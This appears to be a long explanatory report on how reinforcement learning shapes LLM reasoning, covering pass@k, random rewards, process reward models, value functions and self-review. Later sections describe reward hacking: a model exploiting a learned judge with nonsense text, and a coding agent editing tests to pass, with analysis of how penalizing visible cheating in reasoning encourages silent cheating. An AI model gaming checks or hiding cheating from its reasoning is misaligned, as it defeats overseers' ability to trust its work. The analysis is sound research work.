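The best-known evidence for latent ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, meaning models before reinforcement learning, with trained versions of the same models. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a problem with pass rate p:

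pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a pass rate of 0.5%, a model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

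Training can raise a model's average pass rate while narrowing the range of problems it solves. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. The average pass rate rises from 10% to 45%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from about 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems with a pass rate near 100% and the number with a pass rate of zero.

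A maths answer can be right by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K. They also tested a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which the models trained with outcome reward had not done.

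These results show that base models can write correct solutions, but not that they can recognise them. One correct answer among 1,024 is of little use without an answer key to identify it. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities.

### Problems just out of reach

Nobody knows exactly what commercial models saw in pretraining, so it is hard to say which of their abilities reinforcement learning added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models themselves on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if every step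 was correct.

On problems of familiar length, single-attempt accuracy rose but pass@128 did not, in line with the earlier result. On longer problems, pass@128 also rose, by up to 42%, when the models trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a few of which the base model could still solve. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't have this effect.

Outcome rewards also worked only when pretraining had included enough examples of the problem's setting. When the researchers moved the same arithmetic into a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school, training with outcome rewards failed if at most 0.1% of the pretraining examples used the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although all the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

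*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture in models with 12 and 14 billion weights. Training on mathematics usually raised single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the 14-billion-weight Qwen model rarely solved before training, both measures rose, single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

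A higher pass@1024 does not prove that a model learned a new method. If training raises a pass rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to 64%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in that sense every solution is latent in it. In practice, it matters whether the solution is common enough for training to find.

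Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by their main strategy. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which is faster. But 16 responses are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of samples that size.

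*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to think that little of the gain from outcome reward in mathematics comes from new abilities. It finds that reinforcement learning mainly re-ranks tokens the base model already favours, at a small number of points where the model is uncertain. A method that adjusts only those points, without reinforcement learning, matched or beat the models trained with it on maths benchmarks, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

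### Easier problems first

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how outcome rewards can reach a task that a model never completes at first. Suppose a task has L steps and the model takes each one correctly with probability s. Slightly simplified, their theory says that the strength of the push from training is proportional to:

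s^L × (1 − s)

If s, the chance of completing each step, is 50%, the model completes a 5-step task once in 32 attempts, but a 45-step task only once in about 35 trillion. Practice on the short task raises s. At 95%, the model completes the long task in about 10% of attempts and can start learning from it. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because it emerges even though the problems are mixed at random.

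The mixture needs intermediate problems because of the factor 1 − s. Once the model has nearly mastered the short task, that task stops raising s. If the next task is much longer, progress stalls for a long time.

The researchers tested this on multiplication, giving a reward only for an exactly correct product. When a model with 1.5 billion weights practised only 5-digit multiplication, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 training steps. When it practised a mixture of 3 to 9 digits, it learned each length soon after the previous one and had some success even at 9 digits. With a mixture of only 3, 6 and 9 digits, it never learned the 9-digit problems.

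This is a counterexample to Patel's inference, since the model learned from outcomes alone to solve problems whose initial pass rate was too low to learn from directly. However, it learned only a longer combination of familiar steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also require rare skills, which their theory doesn't cover.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Some models improve even when the reward does not favour correct answers. A Qwen model built for mathematics improved with random rewards, rewards for the answer's format, and even rewards for wrong answers (Shao et al., *Spurious Rewards*, 2025, as summarised in Mao, Yu et al., *Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). Other model families benefited less consistently. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. In another group's experiments on newly generated arithmetic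 problems, only correct rewards produced lasting gains.

Mao and colleagues studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained each copy on them, rewarding each attempt either correctly or by a fair coin toss. Neither kind of reward helped copies from early in pretraining. For the copy from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 percentage points, and coin tosses raised it by 4.3.

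At a checkpoint from soon after mid-training began, training with rewards decided only by coin tosses raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%, because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The average change varied across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8 points. Mid-training also included similar maths problems, so the model had probably become more familiar with the type of problem, if not with the exact questions.

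The researchers prove that the coin tosses gave the model no information about which answers were correct. Imagine two training runs with the same starting model, problems, random choices and coin tosses, but with different answer checkers, one of which accepts only wrong answers. The model writes the same first response in both runs and gets the same reward, because the coin decides it. The weights therefore change in the same way, the next response is also the same, and so on until the end. Both runs produce identical weights, so the weights contain no information about the checker. In symbols:

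I(R; C | H, X) = 0

R is the reward, C is whether the response was correct, H is everything that happened earlier in training, and X is the problem. The expression on the left is the number of bits R provides about C to someone who already knows H and X.

Researchers can still add information afterwards by training several times and keeping the run with the best test score. Identifying one of N runs takes at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of eight adds at most 3 bits. This bound doesn't limit the size of the gain, because a single bit can distinguish an excellent run from a useless one. The bound also leaves out anything the researchers learned from correct answers while choosing the training settings.

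The same arithmetic applies to Yue and colleagues' experiments. A checker that picks a correct answer from 1,024 attempts provides up to 10 bits of information on each problem, so part of the base model's success at pass@1024 comes from the checker.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but they can still change a model. Their effects cancel only on average, so each run drifts in a direction that depends on what the model tends to write. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

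The drift can also make a model worse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, random rewards on 100 maths prompts improved a Qwen maths model but cut an OLMo 3 model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. Researchers therefore can't tell from a gain after RLVR how much the model learned from the rewards, unless they also train with random ones. For OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining, about 75 points depended on correct rewards by that comparison.

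### Right answers from rules of thumb

Patel asks how models can be world-class at programming competitions and still leave obvious bugs and badly organised code throughout a project. He suspects that RLVR teaches them to match each type of problem with a familiar line of thought, because this shortcut earns the same reward as a more general method. The shortcut also appears more often, so training strengthens it first.

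Suppose a shortcut makes up 30% of attempts and works 40% of the time, a careful method makes up 1% and works 80% of the time, and everything else fails. The average pass rate is 12.8%. The total push towards each approach is its share of attempts times its advantage (its pass rate minus the average), which is 0.082 for the shortcut and 0.007 for the careful method. The careful method is twice as reliable but gets a twelfth of the push, and it is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts.

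In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found something similar in one of two puzzles. In the first, a model with 7 billion weights had to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time, and in the second, the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. The reward depended only on the size of the set or the length of the sequence, and the test problems had different lengths from the training problems.

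On the scheduling puzzle, the model also got better at finding the actual set. The share of problems where at least one of 256 attempts listed exactly the right activities rose from 14% to 64%. On the sequence puzzle, the model more often gave the right length but remained poor at finding the sequence. After a few updates, it stopped showing its working. Simple features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise, predicted most of the variation in the trained model's answers but none in the base model's.

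When the researchers rewarded only an exactly correct sequence, the model's most common answer contained the right sequence for 42% of problems, up from about 8%. Both rewards were pass-or-fail, but the stricter one is harder to earn with a rule of thumb, which rarely produces the whole sequence. Patel worries that good judgement in software has no equivalent check, even on long tasks.

### Depth and breadth

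In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord tries to explain how reinforcement learning makes large gains from so little information. His best guess is that the lack of information limits breadth more than depth. Reinforcement learning made DeepMind's programs superhuman at Go and many Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so each new model had abilities that surprised its developers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, and says that progress on the benchmarks they target may mean less than it used to.

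Evidence is mixed on whether training in one subject helps in others. Training on mathematics improved Zhu and colleagues' model in three other subjects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same maths training had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model in many tasks outside mathematics.

The shortage of bits probably doesn't cause the narrowness either. Supervised fine-tuning provides far more information, yet when Cheng and colleagues used it on maths solutions, the Gemma model got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that models trained against an answer checker still write poor open-ended responses, whether the prompts are maths problems or varied questions from the web. Using 46 times as many web prompts made little difference. Much of pretraining's breadth probably comes from the variety of its text, and much of RLVR's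 narrowness probably comes from the choice of tasks and what the checker measures.

Mathematical results from 2026 are the strongest evidence that current models can go beyond what people have written. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This is consistent with Ord's view, because he expects depth in the subjects that companies train on, and mathematics is one of them. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that training only makes a model repeat solutions it would have found anyway.

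But we can't tell from the disproof how much outcome reward contributed, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the model. The training may also have rewarded intermediate steps or used written criticism. The model may have made thousands of attempts at the conjecture while a checker discarded the failures, which would also add information. Giving the pretrained model the same number of attempts would show whether reinforcement learning was necessary, but outside researchers don't have that model or a record of the attempts.

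## Can the steps be rewarded as well as the result?

Developers can reward the steps, and doing so helps when they can check the steps reliably. But for most kinds of work, the only available checker is another trained model, and over a long training run the model being trained learns to get high scores for bad steps. Karpathy gave roughly this answer when Patel asked him why nobody had replaced the single final score with feedback on every step.

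Researchers call a score for an intermediate step a process reward, and a model that produces such scores a process reward model. Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed from there. If the model being trained lists 9 as a prime number but usually catches the mistake later, the first kind would give the step a low score, and the second would hardly change its estimate.

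### Who labels the steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used human annotators to label steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The annotators read 1,560 solutions that a language model had written to GSM8K problems and marked the first major mistake in each, if there was one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect, which produced 9,856 labelled steps. A six-step solution has seven possible verdicts (a first mistake at any of the six steps, or none), so a verdict can provide up to log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. Marking the final answer provides at most 1 bit.

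A reward model then learned to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The researchers had the main model write 96 versions of each step, kept the one the reward model scored highest and continued from there. The main model learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

Step-by-step supervision hardly changed how often the final answers were right. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one that imitated people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Supervision made more difference to the reasoning behind the right answers. The best model trained directly on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of the problems it got right, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on step scores. These two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. They fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if both annotators had to see a mistake, and rise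 to 22.8% and 7.1% if only one did.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on final answers alone, by having it predict after each step whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Reinforcement learning against this model cut the reasoning mistakes to 5.5%. In school maths at least, a model can therefore recover much of the information about steps from many outcomes.

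Lightman and colleagues (2023) scaled up human labelling to about 800,000 step labels for MATH, a set of harder problems than GSM8K. Their step scores were much better than whole-solution scores at picking out correct solutions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest that step scores matter more on MATH than on GSM8K because MATH solutions have more steps.

To avoid the cost of human annotators, Wang and colleagues had a second model finish the problem eight times from each step of a solution. A step counted as good if at least one of the eight attempts reached the known answer. This makes some labels wrong. If a step contains an error but the second model still reaches the right answer from there 10% of the time, the step gets a good label in 57% of cases. A correct step gets a bad label in 66% of cases if the second model reaches the right answer from there only 5% of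 the time.

All the information in these labels comes from final answers, so the method needs many more of them to locate mistakes. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. If those had six steps each on average, the labels required about 21 million completions. That is four times as many as in R1-Zero's whole training run, though these completions were much shorter.

They then trained a Mistral model with 7 billion weights by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method, with a reward after every step. Its score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when it was trained with a single learned score for the whole solution. On GSM8K its score rose from 77.9% to 84.1% with step scores and to 81.8% with the whole-solution score. Step scores were better by about two points on both tests, but neither reward was a plain check against the answer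 key, so the experiment doesn't compare step scores with RLVR.

The step scores helped more when used to choose among finished solutions. Accuracy on MATH rose from 33.0% to 43.5% when the trained Mistral model wrote many solutions to each problem and the scores selected one.

### Turning scores into rewards

The way trainers add up step scores can itself create bad incentives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this formula:

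reward for step t = log q(step t is correct)

Here q is the probability that the process reward model computes from the problem and the solution so far. A step with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with 0.5 gets −0.69. Every reward is negative, so the model being trained can raise its total by writing fewer steps. Ten careful steps at 0.9 add up to −1.05, while two large steps at 0.7 add up to −0.71.

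Adding the probabilities has the opposite fault, since twenty trivial steps at 0.99 then score higher than ten useful ones at 0.9. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success avoids both problems, because the changes always add up to the final result minus the first estimate, however many steps there are. But this requires a model that predicts success well.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

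DeepSeek tried process reward models while it was developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. Outside tidy problems, it is hard to say where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
3. The main model inevitably learns to exploit a learned judge, and retraining the judge takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

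The third reason is unrelated to steps, and DeepSeek also rejected learned judges of final answers for reasoning tasks. Its researchers found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Wang and colleagues' results, but that they were not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. The researchers gave no figures for these attempts and said that these failures do not show that the approach can't work.

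### Nonsense with full marks

Karpathy described to Patel an example of a model exploiting a judge. A language model judge scored each solution, and another model trained on those scores. Training went well until the reward jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly, with something like two plus three, and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave a 100% probability of being correct.

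The judge had never seen such text in training, so it had not learned to give it a low score. A model with billions of weights has a great many such inputs, called adversarial examples. Policy gradients are good at finding them because they reinforce whatever scores well. Suppose the judge scores 16 attempts at a hard problem, giving 0.1 to each of 15 genuine but failed attempts and 1 to a single piece of nonsense. GRPO then assigns an advantage of +0.84 to every token of the nonsense and −0.06 to every token of the genuine attempts.

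Even a rare flaw in the judge can come up many times during training. If one attempt in 100,000 hit the flaw, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would hit it about 53 times. Using the judge only to choose the best of a few hundred finished solutions is much safer, because the model that wrote them was not trained on the judge's scores.

Karpathy guessed that training against a language-model judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. DeepSeek trained against learned reward models for longer than 20 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. It used them for general tasks, such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked the same kind of exploitation.

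### Repairing the judge

The obvious fix is to add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy said that every judge retrained this way still has adversarial examples, because their number is unlimited. He thought they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds, but he wasn't sure and still thought the field needed other ideas.

Developers can also train the judge to write out its reasoning. DeepSeek trained the reward model for V3, the model from which it built R1, on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits this with reducing exploitation of the reward model on some tasks. GenPRM, a process reward model from 2025, writes out its reasoning before it marks a step right or wrong, according to *PRO-Step* (2026).

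A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For a financial report, these might include whether the total is right and whether the report names the filing its figures came from. Ten yes-or-no questions can provide up to 10 bits, although adding the answers into one score loses most of this. The partial credit that made training work on one AIME problem was in effect a rubric with five items. A rubric leaves a judge less room for vague approval, but a model still has to judge each item. Writing a rubric also takes expert labour, and the reward ignores anything the experts leave out.

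Giving the judge the correct answer makes judging much easier. DeepSeek found that a language model comparing a response with a reference answer resisted exploitation about as well as fixed rules did. This worked for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but much less well for long pieces of writing.

Other researchers replace the judge's opinion with a mechanical check. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. This improves the labels, but the trained model is still a neural network that another model could learn to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids a learned judge by having each step declare its output type, which a program can then check. The check can confirm that a step returned a list of dates, but not that the dates are correct.

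### Recent results for reasoning and agents

Newer process reward models do improve training modestly. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a limited number of step labels with plentiful final results. Their model treats every partial solution as either valid or invalid and learns how validity passes from one step to the next, which lets the final result inform the scores of earlier steps. On average it beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model, by 5.6% when the scores guided a search through possible solutions and by 2.1% when they served as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the gain was again larger for selection than for training.

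These models may also not transfer to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that process rewards improve credit assignment but advises against using them as the main reward, because models trained directly on them learn to exploit quirks in the rewards.

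Steps are harder to reward when the model is an agent, because it is often unclear whether a single action was right. Opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant may be a mistake or a sensible precaution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers therefore have to estimate an action's value from how the episode ended, which brings back the shortage of information that step rewards were meant to fix. When an agent answers questions by searching documents, as in *PRO-Step*, a judge has to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it.

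Step rewards have worked well for agents when a program could compute a step's value. In Zou and colleagues' preference task, for example, a program could check from the two items whether a question was informative, and from the simulated user's true preferences whether the agent had used the answer well. People training a coding agent have no such formula for identifying a good design decision.

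### Value functions

A value function is another way to credit individual steps. It resembles a process reward model that estimates the chance of success, but trainers use its predictions as a baseline that changes with every token, rather than adding them to the reward.

Take the coding agent that deletes a necessary file ten minutes into an hour's work and then fails. Suppose a value function puts its chance of success at 0.25 before the deletion and 0.02 afterwards. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the later changes in the prediction, including the final surprise when the result arrives. It multiplies a change that comes l tokens later by λˡ, where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that the trainers choose. The two extremes compare with GRPO as follows:

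| Part of the episode | GRPO | Value function, λ = 1 | Value function, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes before the deletion | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| The deletion | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Fifty minutes after it | −0.25 | −0.02 | 0, then −0.02 at the end |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual result minus the current prediction. This removes the blame from the last fifty minutes but not from the first ten. With λ = 0, nearly all the blame falls on the deletion, but only if the value function's prediction drops right after it. If the prediction drops only when an error message appears half an hour later, a harmless command gets the blame. Setting λ to 1 avoids this problem because using the actual result keeps the update right on average, even if the predictions are poor.

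PPO with a value function was standard for language models until GRPO replaced it. DeepSeek-R1's developers explain that a value function is usually about as large as the language model itself, and that its estimates are hard to get right. When the only reward comes at the end and the model keeps revising its work, an early passage is a poor predictor of the final answer.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-weight model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the usual default, and nearly matched it with λ at 1. At 0.95, a change in the predicted reward 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so in a long response the final reward has little effect on the credit given to early tokens. DeepSeek concluded that PPO was not worth the trouble, because it needed careful tuning and a second large model just to match GRPO.

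Venkatraman and colleagues, in *Le Critique*, suspect that such tests missed the best settings. For responses of up to 8,192 tokens, they chose λ = 0.999888, a value that tests jumping from 0.95 to 1 would skip. It lets about 40% of the final signal reach the first token, and on a set of reasoning puzzles it earned significantly higher rewards than λ = 1.

### A value function that sees the answer

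The main proposal from work at the French company Mistral AI is to give the value function information that the model in training can't see. A reference solution makes prediction much easier, because the value function only has to judge whether the attempt is heading towards it. When no reference exists, the value function can use the other attempts at the same problem and their rewards.

This seems like cheating, but it doesn't bias the update. Recall the model that restates the question in 60% of its attempts, where each attempt pushes the habit up by 0.4 units or down by 0.6 before the advantage scales the push. If the baseline is 0.5 in both cases, its average contribution is:

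0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0

The same is true of any other number, including one based on the answer key. But suppose the baseline were 0.5 after restating and 0.2 otherwise. Its average contribution would then be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072. The update subtracts the baseline, so this would discourage restating whether or not it helped. So, given everything written before a token, the baseline must not depend on which token the model chooses. A reference answer meets this condition because it existed before the attempt, and other attempts meet it because the model wrote them independently.

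Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights:

- In two experiments on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, the value function saw the correct answer. One made a single attempt at each puzzle and the other made eight.
- On CodeIO, where the model predicts what a program will output or which input would produce a given output, the value function saw the three other attempts and their rewards.
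- On Sudoku, the model filled in one cell per turn and the value function saw the completed grid.

The informed value function led to the highest reward in all four. Its advantage was smaller on Reasoning Gym with eight attempts than with one, and largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary value function would have to solve much of the puzzle to evaluate a move. The CodeIO result may matter most in practice because it required no answer key. On CodeIO, the ordinary value function did slightly worse than GRPO's group average, and the informed one did better than both.

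The comparison with GRPO isn't quite fair, because the value functions used extra hardware. The Sudoku runs took six machines with value functions and four without, and the Reasoning Gym runs with eight attempts took four with them and two without. The extra machines could have collected more attempts for GRPO. The comparison between the ordinary and informed value functions is fairer, because both used the same hardware. The researchers ran each experiment only two or three times, and no episode exceeded 32,768 tokens. They expect larger benefits in long agent tasks but haven't tested any.

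Trainers who don't want to depend on a new value function can blend it with the group average. Venkatraman and colleagues call their version TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other attempts + ρ × value function's prediction

The weight ρ (rho) starts at 0 and adjusts to the mixture that best predicts the rewards. TETHER beat an ordinary value function on all four tasks tested. It beat the group average on two, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

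An informed value function reduces noise, but it doesn't help with a task the model always fails. The correct prediction is then 0 at every token, and every advantage is also 0, even if the value function is given the full solution. On a set of formal proofs, the 4-billion-weight Qwen model gave the researchers no signal to train on, so they had to switch to a newer model.

The method also can't use feedback on the finished attempt. A comment such as "Decision 417 deleted a file you needed" depends on what the model wrote, so it fails the condition. In the extreme case, a value function given the final reward would predict it perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. Methods that train directly on written feedback can use such comments, but they change the training objective.

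### Rewarding the written reasoning

Step rewards are attractive for safety because they can discourage a model from reaching the right result in the wrong way. Outcome rewards reinforce a lucky guess, a rule of thumb or a tampered test as strongly as honest work. Uesato and colleagues argue that people who must understand the steps to approve them may also be better able to notice deceptive or unethical actions.

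For a reasoning model, though, many of the steps are text in which it works through the problem, and people who monitor models read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a coding agent works honestly in 70% of its attempts and passes 30% of those. In another 20% it edits the tests so that they pass, and its reasoning mentions this. In the last 10% it edits them without any mention. Trainers could subtract 1 from the reward when the reasoning mentions the trick, or when a program detects the edit itself. The total push on each behaviour, its share of attempts times its advantage, would be:

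| Behaviour | Outcome reward only | Penalty for the reasoning | Penalty for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | −0.147 | −0.007 | +0.063 |
| Edits tests and mentions it | +0.098 | −0.062 | −0.042 |
| Edits tests without mentioning it | +0.049 | +0.069 | −0.021 |

The penalty on the reasoning suppresses open cheating but strengthens silent cheating, so the reasoning becomes a worse record of what the agent does. The penalty would work as intended if the agent never cheated silently, but trainers can't easily tell whether the agent does, because the reasoning doesn't reveal it. Penalizing the edit discourages both kinds of cheating, but it requires a check that catches the edit.

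DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning for some purposes but not others. Its helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Its safety reward scored the reasoning too, and another reward favoured reasoning in a single language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Before that, annotators and a language model had rewritten samples of reasoning in a conversational style to use as training examples. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

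A value function can take the reasoning as input without putting this pressure on it. If it is used only as an unbiased baseline, the average update is the same as with outcome rewards alone, so the model isn't rewarded for writing text that raises the value estimate. For the same reason, the value function doesn't discourage cheating. If the model edits the tests, a well-trained value function will raise its estimate of success, because the edit makes a pass more likely.

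## Can a model learn by reviewing its own attempts in text?

A model can learn from a written review of its own attempts, sometimes after only a few. After an attempt, the model (or a second one) reads the record and writes down what went wrong and how to avoid it. This lesson goes into the text the model reads at the start of its next attempt, and its weights stay the same. The review works best when something outside the model, such as a failed test, shows that the attempt went wrong.

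### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent write reviews of its own attempts at a text game set in a household. In one task, it had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from the desk that also held the lamp, walked to another desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its review, it noted where the lamp was, and its second attempt succeeded in a few moves. With up to three such reviews in its prompt, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. An agent that retried without writing reviews stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round.

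A simple rule told the agent when it had failed, for example because it had taken more than 30 actions. For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the researchers measured what the tests and the written review each contributed:

| | No written review | Written review |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, and it made harmful edits. With tests alone, it found errors but didn't fix them. The experiment is small, since an eight-point difference is only four problems. On another set of problems, wrong programs passed the agent's tests much more often, and Reflexion lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%.

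*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside signal. One model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, up to four times. This improved results by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, most of which involved improving quality, such as making a reply more engaging or code more readable. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with vague criticism and 0 with none.

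On school maths, self-review raised scores by at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its answers in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of the answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

### Correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models often made their answers worse by reviewing them. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review once an answer was correct, the score instead rose to 97.5%. They attributed the gains that Reflexion and a similar method had reported on reasoning tasks to this kind of use of the correct answers.

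The effect of a review on accuracy is:

change = (share wrong × chance of fixing a wrong answer) − (share right × chance of spoiling a right one)

If a model gets 4.5% of answers wrong, a review that fixed half of them would raise accuracy by 2.25 points. If the review also spoiled 3% of the right answers, it would lose 2.9 points, more than it gained. A good model must therefore judge very reliably when to keep its answer.

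Review may also help less than other uses of the same computation. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Newer models do better, mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. In SAT puzzles, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Review raised accuracy on these puzzles from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the items for any model.

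On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro's second pass corrected 10.6% of the items but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, a net gain of about one percentage point. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less from a second pass partly because they already correct themselves while reasoning. The strongest current models are newer than any of the five models tested.

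Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), reports that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because those errors are deeper. Stav and colleagues' figures only partly support this. On one set of open-ended reasoning problems, the strongest model fixed 9% of its wrong answers, while the others fixed 14% to 24%. On each of the other three tests with such figures, at least one other model fixed a smaller share than the strongest model did.

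### Lessons that outlast the task

Reflexion's lessons help an agent retry the same task. In May 2025, Karpathy proposed "system prompt learning", which would keep more general lessons in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. After working something out, the model would add a note, such as which approach to try on a certain kind of problem. He argued that reviewing an attempt gives far richer feedback than a single reward, and that such knowledge should not go straight into the weights. He left open how the edits should work. That October he told Patel that agents still lacked this kind of memory: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

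Many agents now keep notes between sessions. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) lists several examples. Anthropic's "Dreaming" feature consolidates what agents recorded in past sessions, and Nous Research's Hermes agent writes and reorganises its own skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of work). ACE, a method from 2025, adds strategies to a growing playbook because repeatedly rewriting a prompt tends to lose detail. Wang and colleagues observe that most such systems check a new lesson only after saving it, if at all.

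### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

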